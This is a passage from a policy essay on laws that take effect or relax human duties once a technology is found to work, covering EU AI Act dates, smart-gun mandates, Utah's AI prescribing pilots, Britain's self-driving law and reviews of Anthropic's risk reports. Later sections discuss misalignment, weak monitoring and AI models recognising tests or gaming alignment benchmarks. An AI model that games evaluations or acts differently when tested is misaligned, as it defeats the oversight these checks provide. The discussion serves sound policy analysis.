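The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026, and the committees adopted theirs five days later by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The final law, Regulation 2026/1744, sets the fixed dates that the Commission had proposed as backstops. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original duties for standalone systems would have applied.

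According to the law firm Cooley, the EU postponed the duties mainly because the standards were missing. That doesn't explain why it also dropped the trigger. Niestadt lists the bodies that wanted fixed dates but doesn't give their reasons. One likely reason is that a company can budget more easily for a fixed date than for a decision that might come at six months' notice.

Fixed dates also had no downside for industry in this case. If the Commission had confirmed on the day the law came into force that support was available, the duties for standalone systems would have started in late January 2027, about ten months before the date the EU chose. By turning the backstops into fixed dates, lawmakers ruled out an earlier start, so a company that wanted as much time as possible would have had every reason to agree.

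Small firms worried instead that the compliance date would arrive before the standards were ready. The fixed dates do not protect them against that, and the Commission's backstops would not have either. Consumer and civil-society groups objected to the delay itself, however the EU arranged it.

### The delay objection

On the podcast, the host, Rozenshtein, and his colleagues debated whether a trigger is just a polite way of delaying regulation. Rozenshtein said that critics who care about safety would see it that way. He pointed out that California regulators have often told car makers to cut emissions by a certain date without knowing whether the technology existed, so the car makers had to find it. He asked why a legislature shouldn't give AI developers two or three years to work out how to comply cheaply.

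Frazier agreed that a trigger favours delay to some degree, but argued that the wait should be short because AI is closer to doing this kind of work than technology has been in other fields. He also thinks the trigger forces legislators to weigh the innovation they might lose by regulating early. O'Keefe, who worries more about regulating too late, compared the trigger with the alternative, which he thinks is usually no action.

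Bryan Miller, who helped lead the campaign for New Jersey's smart-gun law, told WHYY that he had accepted the wait for the technology as a compromise that helped to get the law passed. This supports O'Keefe on one point, since it shows that a trigger can win votes that a plain mandate would not. But the campaigners gained nothing from the compromise in more than 15 years, and Miller came to blame himself for it, which counts against O'Keefe on another point.

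Under the sample AI clause, the secretary of commerce need never make a determination, although O'Keefe and Frazier say that a legislature could require one. As a safeguard, the New Jersey clause required the attorney general to report every six months. That duty made the state answer the question but did not guarantee a positive finding. A reporting duty is still useful, because a written refusal gives reasons that others can check. The 2014 report showed legislators exactly which words had excluded the iP1, and the 2019 law changed them.

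Rozenshtein also raised the opposite objection with O'Keefe. He argued that if a law is worth its cost today, the legislature should pass it today, and if it isn't, Congress has better uses for its limited time than a law that may never apply. O'Keefe agreed that this would be right for some problems. But he thinks a society should be willing to spend heavily to prevent the engineering of new pathogens, and that a binding law, unlike a vague intention to act later, gives companies a reason to work on cheaper methods.

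Another option is to regulate now and expect the cost to fall. O'Keefe and Frazier cite the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's limits on carbon emissions from power stations, where the cost of compliance turned out well below the first estimates, largely because renewable energy became cheaper. They consider this approach risky for AI because nobody knows how fast compliance tools will improve, and firms would bear the full cost until they did.

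### Backstop dates

Frazier answered the delay objection by suggesting that the law could take effect anyway if no tool was available within, say, 18 months or three years, a possibility he said the paper had not considered. This deadline would put firms on notice and give toolmakers a reason to hurry.

If a law waits indefinitely for a tool to qualify, a firm that dislikes the law gains from every year in which none does. Suppose that complying would cost the firm $50,000 a year with a good tool and $1 million a year by hand. Keeping the tool off the market would save the firm $50,000 a year. If the law has a backstop, a date after which it applies even without a qualifying tool, the lack of a tool costs the firm an extra $950,000 a year once that date has passed, so the firm would then want the tool to succeed.

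The backstop works in this example because the firm has another way to comply. New Jersey had no such alternative in 2002, so if the law had taken effect on a fixed date with no smart guns on sale, it would have banned nearly all sales of new handguns in the state. A legislature would be unlikely to let that happen. Gun-control advocates told WHYY that they would like a revived law to have a hard deadline, but a deadline isn't very credible when nobody sells the product. Most AI compliance tasks do have an alternative, because people already do them, though slowly and at a high price.

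If the backstop takes effect before the tool is ready, small firms face the burden that the trigger was meant to prevent. A legislature could reduce that burden by applying the backstop only to large developers, such as those above the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53, and letting smaller ones wait for the tool. Dangerous models from small developers would then go unchecked for longer. Whether that is acceptable depends on the risk, and for pathogens it may well not be.

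O'Keefe and Frazier proposed a trigger because AI progress is so uncertain that a fixed start date is hard to choose. One side fears the date will be too late, and the other fears it will be too early. A backstop, the date the law takes effect even if no tool has appeared, is easier to choose because the law can still begin earlier if one does. Setting a backstop too late therefore does less harm than setting a fixed start date too late, though setting either too early does the same harm.

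Legislatures can also move a backstop, as the EU did with its fixed date when the standards failed to appear. But this took a Commission proposal, votes in the Parliament and the Council, and eight months of public argument in which consumer groups, doctors and industry took part. Nobody had to vote to stop New Jersey's smart-gun law from taking effect. A backstop means that a law's opponents need a majority to delay it, when otherwise they would need only an official who keeps finding that the technology isn't ready.

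### The discouragement objection

Rozenshtein also asked why Silicon Valley would build compliance tools if a working tool would bring the law into effect. O'Keefe answered that an agreement among firms to hold back would probably violate antitrust law, and that any one firm could profit by building a tool anyway. He expects most toolmakers to be other companies building on existing AI models. The big developers would find it hard to stop them, partly because openly available models are not far behind the best ones. Frazier added that if governments are willing to pay for a tool, someone will want to build it for the money.

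New Jersey's law is the obvious test of these replies because the legislature also meant it to create a market. Its sponsor, state senator Loretta Weinberg, told MPR News in 2014 that the mandate had become an obstacle to smart guns, "the exact opposite of what we really intended to do". She offered to repeal it if the National Rifle Association would publicly promise not to obstruct the technology, but received no reply. David Kopel of the Cato Institute, a critic of the law, gave the same account of its effect. Weinberg's account is more persuasive because she was admitting her own mistake.

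The law was probably not the only obstacle. Engineers were still trying to make the electronics survive the heat and shock of firing. An official of the gun industry's trade association worried about dead batteries, and the head of the state's rifle and pistol clubs said there was no demand. No police force had agreed to use smart guns. Steve Morton, a Connecticut entrepreneur who had tried to develop one, told WHYY that people had ridiculed and harassed him. He gave up more than a decade before the interview, so the 2002 law may have had little to do with his troubles. No one can say how many smart guns Americans would have bought without the mandate.

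Armatix, though, was the kind of company O'Keefe's reply relies on, an outsider that could have gained a great deal from the mandate. It built the pistol and sold it in Europe. Angry customers persuaded two shops not to stock the pistol, so gun makers did not have to conspire against Armatix, and antitrust law is little help against that kind of customer pressure.

A seller of AI compliance tools would need the cooperation of AI developers. It would not need shops, and developers have no equivalent of the gun owners who telephoned. But to show that a tool works in practice, the seller has to run it on real models and records, which belong to the firms the law would regulate. Those firms could decline to take part in trials, or test a tool privately and not disclose the results. The tool might then exist without anyone being able to prove how accurate it was. Open models would help the seller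 build the tool but would not give it access to a developer's incident logs.

A legislature has several ways to prevent this. It could require developers to supply test material before the act's other duties begin. It could also pay for the tool, as California must do for microstamping components. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest public data sets for building such tools, subsidised computing, early access to restricted AI models, and advance market commitments, in which a government or charity promises to buy a product if somebody makes it. An advance commitment might have helped Armatix, which had a product but no shop willing to sell it.

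California's experience with an earlier microstamping requirement suggests that a mandate without a trigger may also fail to produce the required technology when the industry would rather lose the sales. According to industry figures that NIST cites, the number of handgun models approved for sale in the state fell by about half when it enforced the requirement, because manufacturers would not make compliant pistols. In court papers from 2013 and 2014, the heads of Smith & Wesson and Ruger said that complying was impossible. Both companies opposed the law, so their statements do not settle whether they were unable or unwilling to comply.

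The size of the consequence also matters. Under the 2002 law, one smart gun in one shop anywhere in the United States would eventually have ended the sale of all other new handguns in New Jersey. Under the 2019 law, the first approved gun only requires each dealer to stock one. New Jersey's microstamping law follows the same pattern and gives buyers a 10% rebate, up to $30. These two laws give opponents much less reason to fight the first working product, but they do less to change what people buy.

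An AI law could start in a similarly modest way. When an official first found that a tool met the conditions, developers would have to run it on new models and send the results to the regulator, but they could still export the models. The restrictions would follow a year later if the tool had kept working well. The year of results would give the official field evidence that wasn't available for the first finding, and a developer who objected to the law would have less to gain by keeping the tool out of use.

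## Laws that relax a human duty when a machine performs well

The gun laws in New Jersey and California used a finding about a technology to impose a duty, but officials can also use such a finding to lift one. In Utah, doctors can stop approving certain prescriptions in advance once an AI system has agreed with them often enough. Britain has passed a law that will free the person in the driver's seat from responsibility for the driving once the government has authorised the car to drive itself. European aviation officials considered letting airlines leave one pilot alone at the controls, but a 2025 study for their agency found that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two. The safe harbour that O'Keefe and Frazier propose would also ease duties based on a machine's performance, so it matters how much evidence regulators have required before relaxing a person's duty.

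### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to waive a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule also signs. Its first agreement on prescribing was with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions that a doctor has written. The parties signed in October 2025 and the service opened in January 2026.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title, sets out the terms. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks an electronic prescribing network for a newer prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It may renew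 only the roughly 190 drugs on an agreed list, which includes no controlled substances, and it may not change a dose. As long as Doctronic keeps to these terms, the state's licensing division will not act against it for practising without a licence.

Two later pilots also reduce doctors' involvement in stages. Legion Health's chatbot renews psychiatric prescriptions, and Nolla Health's app issues first prescriptions for acne. The table's Legion figures come from TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, and its Nolla stages come from Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

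| Pilot | Doctor approves each case first | Doctor reviews each case afterwards | Later checks | Agreement with doctors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 | 5–10% a month | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Samples, and audits after incidents | Over 98%, then 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th | A weekly sample | At least 95% |

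The 95% comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes stricter oversight than the press reports do. Two independent doctors approve each early prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only if the AI has also missed no "hard stop", a rule that bars it from treating certain patients, including minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. The last stage is a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one doctor and a weekly sample, but doesn't give the sample's size. A weekly sample could be one prescription or a hundred, so a statute that borrowed the idea would need to set a percentage.

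Every month Doctronic must report how many renewals its AI accepted and refused, and how often doctors agreed with each kind of decision. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. In the second stage it starts counting how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor to review a case. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and may refer any of them.

The agreement runs for 12 months, and either the office or the company can end it earlier for any reason. If Doctronic breaks its obligations and has no adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement becomes void. For pilots like Nolla's, the office also requires the company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to approving every case.

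Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs FDA permission. The FDA authorised the eye-screening software after a trial on 900 people, whereas Utah gathers much of its evidence after patients start using the product.

### Results of the renewal pilot

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises. The sample was small. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 720 and refer the other 280 to a doctor. Doctors checking the 720 would agree with the AI in 91% of cases and want more information in the other 65 or so. A second doctor would then review those 65 and side with the AI in about two-thirds of them. Counting a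 renewal as correct if either doctor approved it raises the agreement rate to 97%.

The 97% figure overstates agreement because the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. The second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If a second doctor had also checked the 655 cases in which the first agreed with the AI, and had questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have agreed with the AI in only 83% of all cases. The way of counting could decide whether a tool advances, since 91% would fall short of the 95% that Nolla needs and 97% would pass. Neither rate would satisfy Legion's agreement.

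The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor would not know that the patient had it. The doctors' association ACP objected more broadly in a letter to Utah's medical board, writing that agreement rates alone do not establish that a tool is safe to use independently. The state has begun its own review of the data.

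Doctors thought that about 87 of the 280 referrals were unnecessary. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. A system that refers fewer cases will usually also approve more cases that it shouldn't, so the agreement rate would have to be measured again after any such change.

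About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

Doctors were the most vocal critics. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state kept the pilot running but set up a joint working group with the board.

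Seven months after the service opened, it was still in its first stage, and a doctor had to approve every renewal. The office has since made it harder to move past that stage. Doctronic could originally apply to advance after 250 cases in total, but now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own, so a good record with blood-pressure pills no longer counts towards antidepressants. The office also removed two drugs from the list.

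### What 500 patients can show

Nolla's 500 patients are enough to measure common events. If doctors' true rate of agreement with the AI were only 90%, the observed rate would almost never reach 95% over 500 cases. A side effect that occurs in one patient in a hundred would very probably appear at least once.

Rare harms are harder to detect. A doctor checks the AI's prescriptions before they reach the first 100 patients, so only the next 400 show what happens when the AI prescribes alone. If none of the 400 comes to serious harm, we can conclude with 95% confidence, by the reasoning behind the 299-case rule, only that the rate is below about one in 130. A harm that struck one patient in 1,000 would have a 67% chance of not appearing among the 400, and one that struck one in 10,000 would have a 96% chance.

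The doctors who review the AI's decisions would also miss some harms. A patient who does not yet know she is pregnant will answer the question about pregnancy wrongly, and the reviewer will read the same wrong answer. Other harms would be hard to attribute to the AI, because acne creams often irritate the skin whoever prescribes them, and the pilot has no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor instead.

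Sampling after the 500th patient can miss most of the AI's serious mistakes. If the AI makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 prescriptions and doctors check a random 10% of them, 10,000 prescriptions would contain ten serious mistakes. The doctors would find one on average, and about a third of the time they would find none.

This is still a sensible amount of evidence for acne creams, because most mistakes would be mild and a patient can stop using the cream. The office says it demands more evidence as the possible harm gets worse and harder to undo. Mistakenly clearing a dangerous AI model would be at the far end of that scale.

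### Britain's self-driving test

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it was designed or adapted so that a feature allows it to travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is watching the vehicle or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The transport secretary applies the test to particular places and conditions, so a car could pass for motorways but not for city streets.

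The transport secretary must also write a statement of safety principles to guide these decisions. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", which is a stricter benchmark than the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

The standard of a careful and competent driver is also harder to measure. Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no worse than average. Nobody publishes a separate death rate for careful and competent drivers. Officials will have to use less direct evidence, such as simulated hazards and minor collisions, and judge what a careful driver would have done.

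The Act moves responsibility from the driver to a company. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives. They must still take over when the car properly warns them, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. The company can be fined or lose its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information. An injured person claims from the vehicle's insurer under a 2018 law and does not have to prove which piece of software failed.

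Unlike the sample trigger clause, the Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform after the finding, and lets it suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

In June 2025 the government said it would put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027 but bring forward small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026. On that timetable, the general scheme for authorising vehicles would not be running at the end of 2026, more than two years after Parliament passed the Act.

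### The second pilot

Large airliners fly with at least two pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of two ways to use fewer. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, there would be only one pilot for the whole flight. The study concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, safety equal to that of two-pilot flying could not be "sufficiently demonstrated" even for extended minimum-crew operations.

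The reasons mostly concern people. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill, and the equipment for detecting this was not good enough. A pilot who has just been woken could take too long to think clearly in an emergency. Nobody would cross-check the lone pilot's actions, and the workload would be heavy if a system failed. The controls would also be unattended whenever the pilot went to the toilet.

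Autopilots already do most of the flying during cruise, and do it well. The second pilot is there largely to notice when something has gone wrong, including with the first pilot. Researchers who tested only how well the autopilot holds its height and course would miss this, and might conclude that the second pilot is unnecessary. An official who wants to lift a human duty therefore needs a list of everything the person does, including things no job description mentions.

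The study found that nobody had shown flying with one pilot at the controls to be as safe as flying with two, though it did not show that it is more dangerous. That was enough to keep the second pilot in place. Officials deciding whether to lift a duty can put the burden of proof on those who want it lifted, because people are already doing the work and can continue.

### Human review of model evaluations

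Suppose a law required a qualified person to review a developer's safety tests before an AI model was released, and the legislature wanted to let an AI system take over the reviews once it had done them well. The legislature could borrow the design used in Utah and Britain, which combines a narrow scope, staged release, continued monitoring, a power to withdraw permission and someone who stays liable. Some of these features would be much easier to apply to safety reviews than others.

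A narrow scope would work for the routine parts of the review. An AI system could check whether every test ran to the end, whether the scores were added correctly, and whether the developer tested the version of the model it plans to release. Hard stops could send a case to a person if data were missing, if a score came close to a danger threshold, or if the model seemed to recognise the test. But a human reviewer, like the second pilot, is also there to notice problems nobody thought to list. Utah can restrict its pilot programs to medicines that doctors have known for years, whereas each new model may behave in ways that its predecessors did not. The legislature could restrict the AI reviewer to models with modest capabilities, but someone would first have to evaluate the models to identify them.

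Staged release depends on having many cases. A developer that releases six models a year would need more than 40 years to reach Doctronic's first 250 cases. The regulator could count individual test transcripts instead, since one evaluation can produce thousands. However, an AI reviewer could grade every transcript correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model. It might be better to count the different models reviewed, pooled across developers. Even then, the regulator would probably have to keep requiring human approval of the final decision for years.

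Monitoring would be easy to set up but less informative than in Utah. People could re-read a random 10% of transcripts each month without seeing the AI's verdicts. Utah also gets reports from patients who have bad reactions and pharmacists who notice a strange renewal. Nobody is in a similar position to notice when a reviewer overlooks a dangerous capability, so the first sign could be an incident. The regulator could make up for some of this by planting faulty transcripts among the real ones. It should also know whether the reviewer and the model under test come from the same developer, since they may then share blind spots.

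An AI law could easily include a power to withdraw permission, as Utah's agreements do by giving the company no right to continue. Withdrawal works in Utah because doctors can still take over the next day. A developer that had dismissed its reviewers could not return to human review so quickly, and the remaining reviewers would be out of practice. The law could require developers to keep enough trained staff and have them review some evaluations from start to finish. Even so, withdrawal would protect only against future mistakes.

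Keeping someone liable carries over most easily, because the developer already bears the duty and would keep it, but the details need care. Utah puts a doctor's name on every AI prescription renewal and tells the public that the doctor's licensing standards are untouched. Under the Doctronic agreement, however, the licensing division will not discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal was to be its named prescriber, so the doctor is less accountable than the signature suggests. Patients keep their right to sue, and companies in the pilots must carry insurance that covers harm by AI or set aside their own money. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford still finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for prescribing errors.

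Britain and Utah both relax the duty to do the work but still allow some claims over bad results. Britain protects the person in the driver's seat but makes a company and an insurer responsible instead. The strongest version of O'Keefe and Frazier's safe harbour would block negligence suits without naming anyone else an injured person could sue. A legislature following Utah could excuse developers from human review but still leave them open to negligence suits. It could also require insurance, although insurers would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened.

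## Who could make the finding, and what each would gain

Someone has to decide that a tool works before a law can take effect or a duty can be eased. Under O'Keefe and Frazier's sample clause, that person is the secretary of commerce. A legislature could also rely on outside auditors, the companies that sell the tools, or the AI developers the law regulates. Whoever decides needs access to the tool and to realistic cases, the skill to run a sound test, and enough independence to report a disappointing result.

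| Candidate | Access | Skill | Independence | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce secretary, advised by NIST | What firms volunteer, unless the act compels more | Strong in measurement, weaker on each duty | Independent of vendors, but not of the president | Political credit, or avoiding blame |
| Independent auditor | One client's internal records | Few qualified firms | The client chooses and pays | Repeat business |
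| Tool vendor | Full access to the tool, little to firms' records | Strong | None | A captive market |
| Regulated AI company | Full access to its own models and records | Strongest | None | Delay, or a burden on smaller rivals |

The candidates who know most also have the most to gain from a particular answer.

### A secretary and a standards agency

On the podcast, Rozenshtein suggested the secretary of commerce because the department includes NIST. O'Keefe agreed, since the United States has no department of AI. NIST also has a centre that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements to let the centre test new models before release. The sample clause would not strengthen that access, because it gives the secretary no power to demand tools, models or incident logs.

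NIST has the right habits for making the finding. It told Congress that nobody had reliable error rates for microstamping, a technology that California had already declared viable. NIST probably found this easier to write because it did not have to make the viability finding itself.

The president can dismiss the secretary at will. Illinois passed its AI law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to Skadden. A secretary in that administration would have little reason to bring a federal AI law into force, and the clause's phrase "reasonable discretion" leaves plenty of room to keep studying the question. A later secretary who wanted the law might certify a weak tool. The court challenge O'Keefe envisages can come only once a company faces enforcement, so it mainly guards against certifying too early.

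### Independent auditors

Neither California nor New York requires independent audits of AI developers, so Illinois will be the first real test of them (Cooley 2026). Illinois's audit requirement applies to a company from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Clark Hill explains that auditors must have shown expertise in frontier model safety and have no financial conflicts. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

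DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act as requiring an audit only of compliance with its section on frontier AI frameworks, which are the safety plans that developers write for themselves. The auditor can therefore confirm that a developer followed its plan even if the plan is a poor way to find out what a model can do. Similarly, an auditor of an approved compliance tool could confirm that a firm ran it properly without learning how often the tool is wrong.

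The developer also chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Economists have tested a remedy for this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. For about half of the plants in their study, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors hired by the plants tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

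Illinois could copy the central fund and the repeat measurements fairly easily. Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, and that pool is still small for frontier AI.

### Tool vendors

A vendor knows its tool's failures better than anyone, so whoever certifies the tool should ask for the vendor's internal test results. But the vendor could not make the finding itself, because a positive finding would create what O'Keefe calls a captive market for its product.

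If 200 firms each bought five evaluations a year at $10,000, the first approved vendor would take in $10 million a year. A tool that misses 1.5% of dangerous models has about a 1% chance of passing the 299-case test by luck. If passing brings the vendor even one year of those sales, that chance is worth about $100,000 in revenue. A vendor that knows its tool is inadequate might enter it anyway if the test cost less than that. The certifier could charge more for testing, but that would also keep out small toolmakers. Requiring vendors to disclose earlier attempts would do less damage.

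Rival vendors are more useful as critics than as certifiers. If the law approved several tools, each vendor would have a reason to look for mistakes in the others' products. The certifier could let vendors submit cases that a competitor's tool gets wrong.

### AI companies that judge their own models

AI companies already make findings about what AI can automate, and their own duties depend on those findings. Several have published safety policies that set capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. One threshold concerns AI research, because models that could do it might speed up AI progress faster than people could make it safe. This is close to an automatability trigger, except that the company runs the test, makes the finding and bears the consequences.

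Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of the company's automated tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

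The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 2% and one who put it at 45% would have given the same answer. Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, any misunderstanding that led others to understate the risk would have gone uncorrected.

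Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. The questionnaire also named the threshold in its title, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option such as "very unlikely" (below 1%).

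METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, of the model automating a scientific field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It also argued that Anthropic was ruling out the wrong thing, because research could accelerate enormously without being fully automated if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction.

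Anthropic adopted a different threshold in July. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), it requires that the company observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI's own research work plausibly explain the change. This threshold answers METR's objection about partial automation and replaces a question about opinions with a measurable rate.

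However, the rate looks different from outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That reading no longer works when the scores of unreleased models are included. An official without access to those scores could make an honest but wrong finding.

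METR did get access to training metrics, internal models' benchmark scores, forecasts and interviews with staff. It estimated that progress at Anthropic had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold of two lies inside that range, and people have described the result differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote for herself, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

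Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires researchers to work roughly ten times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power and because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. A statute triggered when AI "doubled the speed of research" could therefore take effect years earlier if it meant the researchers' work than if it meant the resulting progress.

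Other companies use their own thresholds. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the claims of a letter that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, including that these companies are close to fully automating AI research. A legislature would have to choose a common definition before it could apply one company's finding to the whole industry.

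### METR's review of misalignment risk

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. METR published its review on 20 October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or its alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

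An official who asked only whether METR agreed would record a yes and miss most of this. A tool can pass a test because it is good or because the test could not detect its faults. Anyone who certifies a compliance tool should therefore also have to say how likely the test was to fail a bad one. That probability can be calculated for a test of error rates, but nobody yet knows how to calculate it for a test of misalignment.

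The terms of the review were also weak. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Access has since improved. The Japanese editor Akinai (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that since 15 October, six METR staff have had nearly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Better access has made it harder to publish the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative for its study of research speed, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October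 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

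Gyges is right that the evaluator's access can be revoked, and a statute could fix this by making access a legal right. The evidence on independence is more mixed. METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate twice in 2026, and has said that Anthropic may already have crossed a threshold the company says it is only approaching. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to do that. But METR has so far agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk each time, so nobody has seen what would happen if it disagreed.

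### The Goodhart objection

On the podcast, Rozenshtein raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops measuring well once people make it their target. He said that if a machine can check compliance, companies might train their models to pass the check and ignore the purpose of the rule.

Frazier replied that people distort a measure when it brings a reward. In his view, automated compliance only takes over background tasks that a firm already does and gives the firm no special relief, so an AI startup would have no reason to change its behaviour. O'Keefe accepted more of the objection. He said that such problems arise wherever people set measures, and that AI systems may exploit a measure more aggressively than people would. He added that legislatures and regulators still have to choose good measures, and that AI might help them spot weak ones while drafting.

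Frazier's reply works for a transparency report, where a firm gains little by influencing the software that writes it, but not for the bill in his own paper. Under that bill, a developer could freely export a model that the tool clears, so a single verdict would bring a large reward. The safe harbour would also offer legal protection.

O'Keefe's reply is more candid, but it leaves the hardest part to the legislature. A legislature may take years to change a measure it has chosen, while a developer can adjust its model every week. Letting a regulator change the test without amending the act would help. Toolmakers will also design their tools to meet the 1% limits and the price cap, since those are measures too.

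Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software recognised laboratory test conditions and turned the pollution controls up. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had to write that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is already hard to tell whether companies' training just teaches models to game alignment benchmarks.

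### Fighting the finding instead of the law

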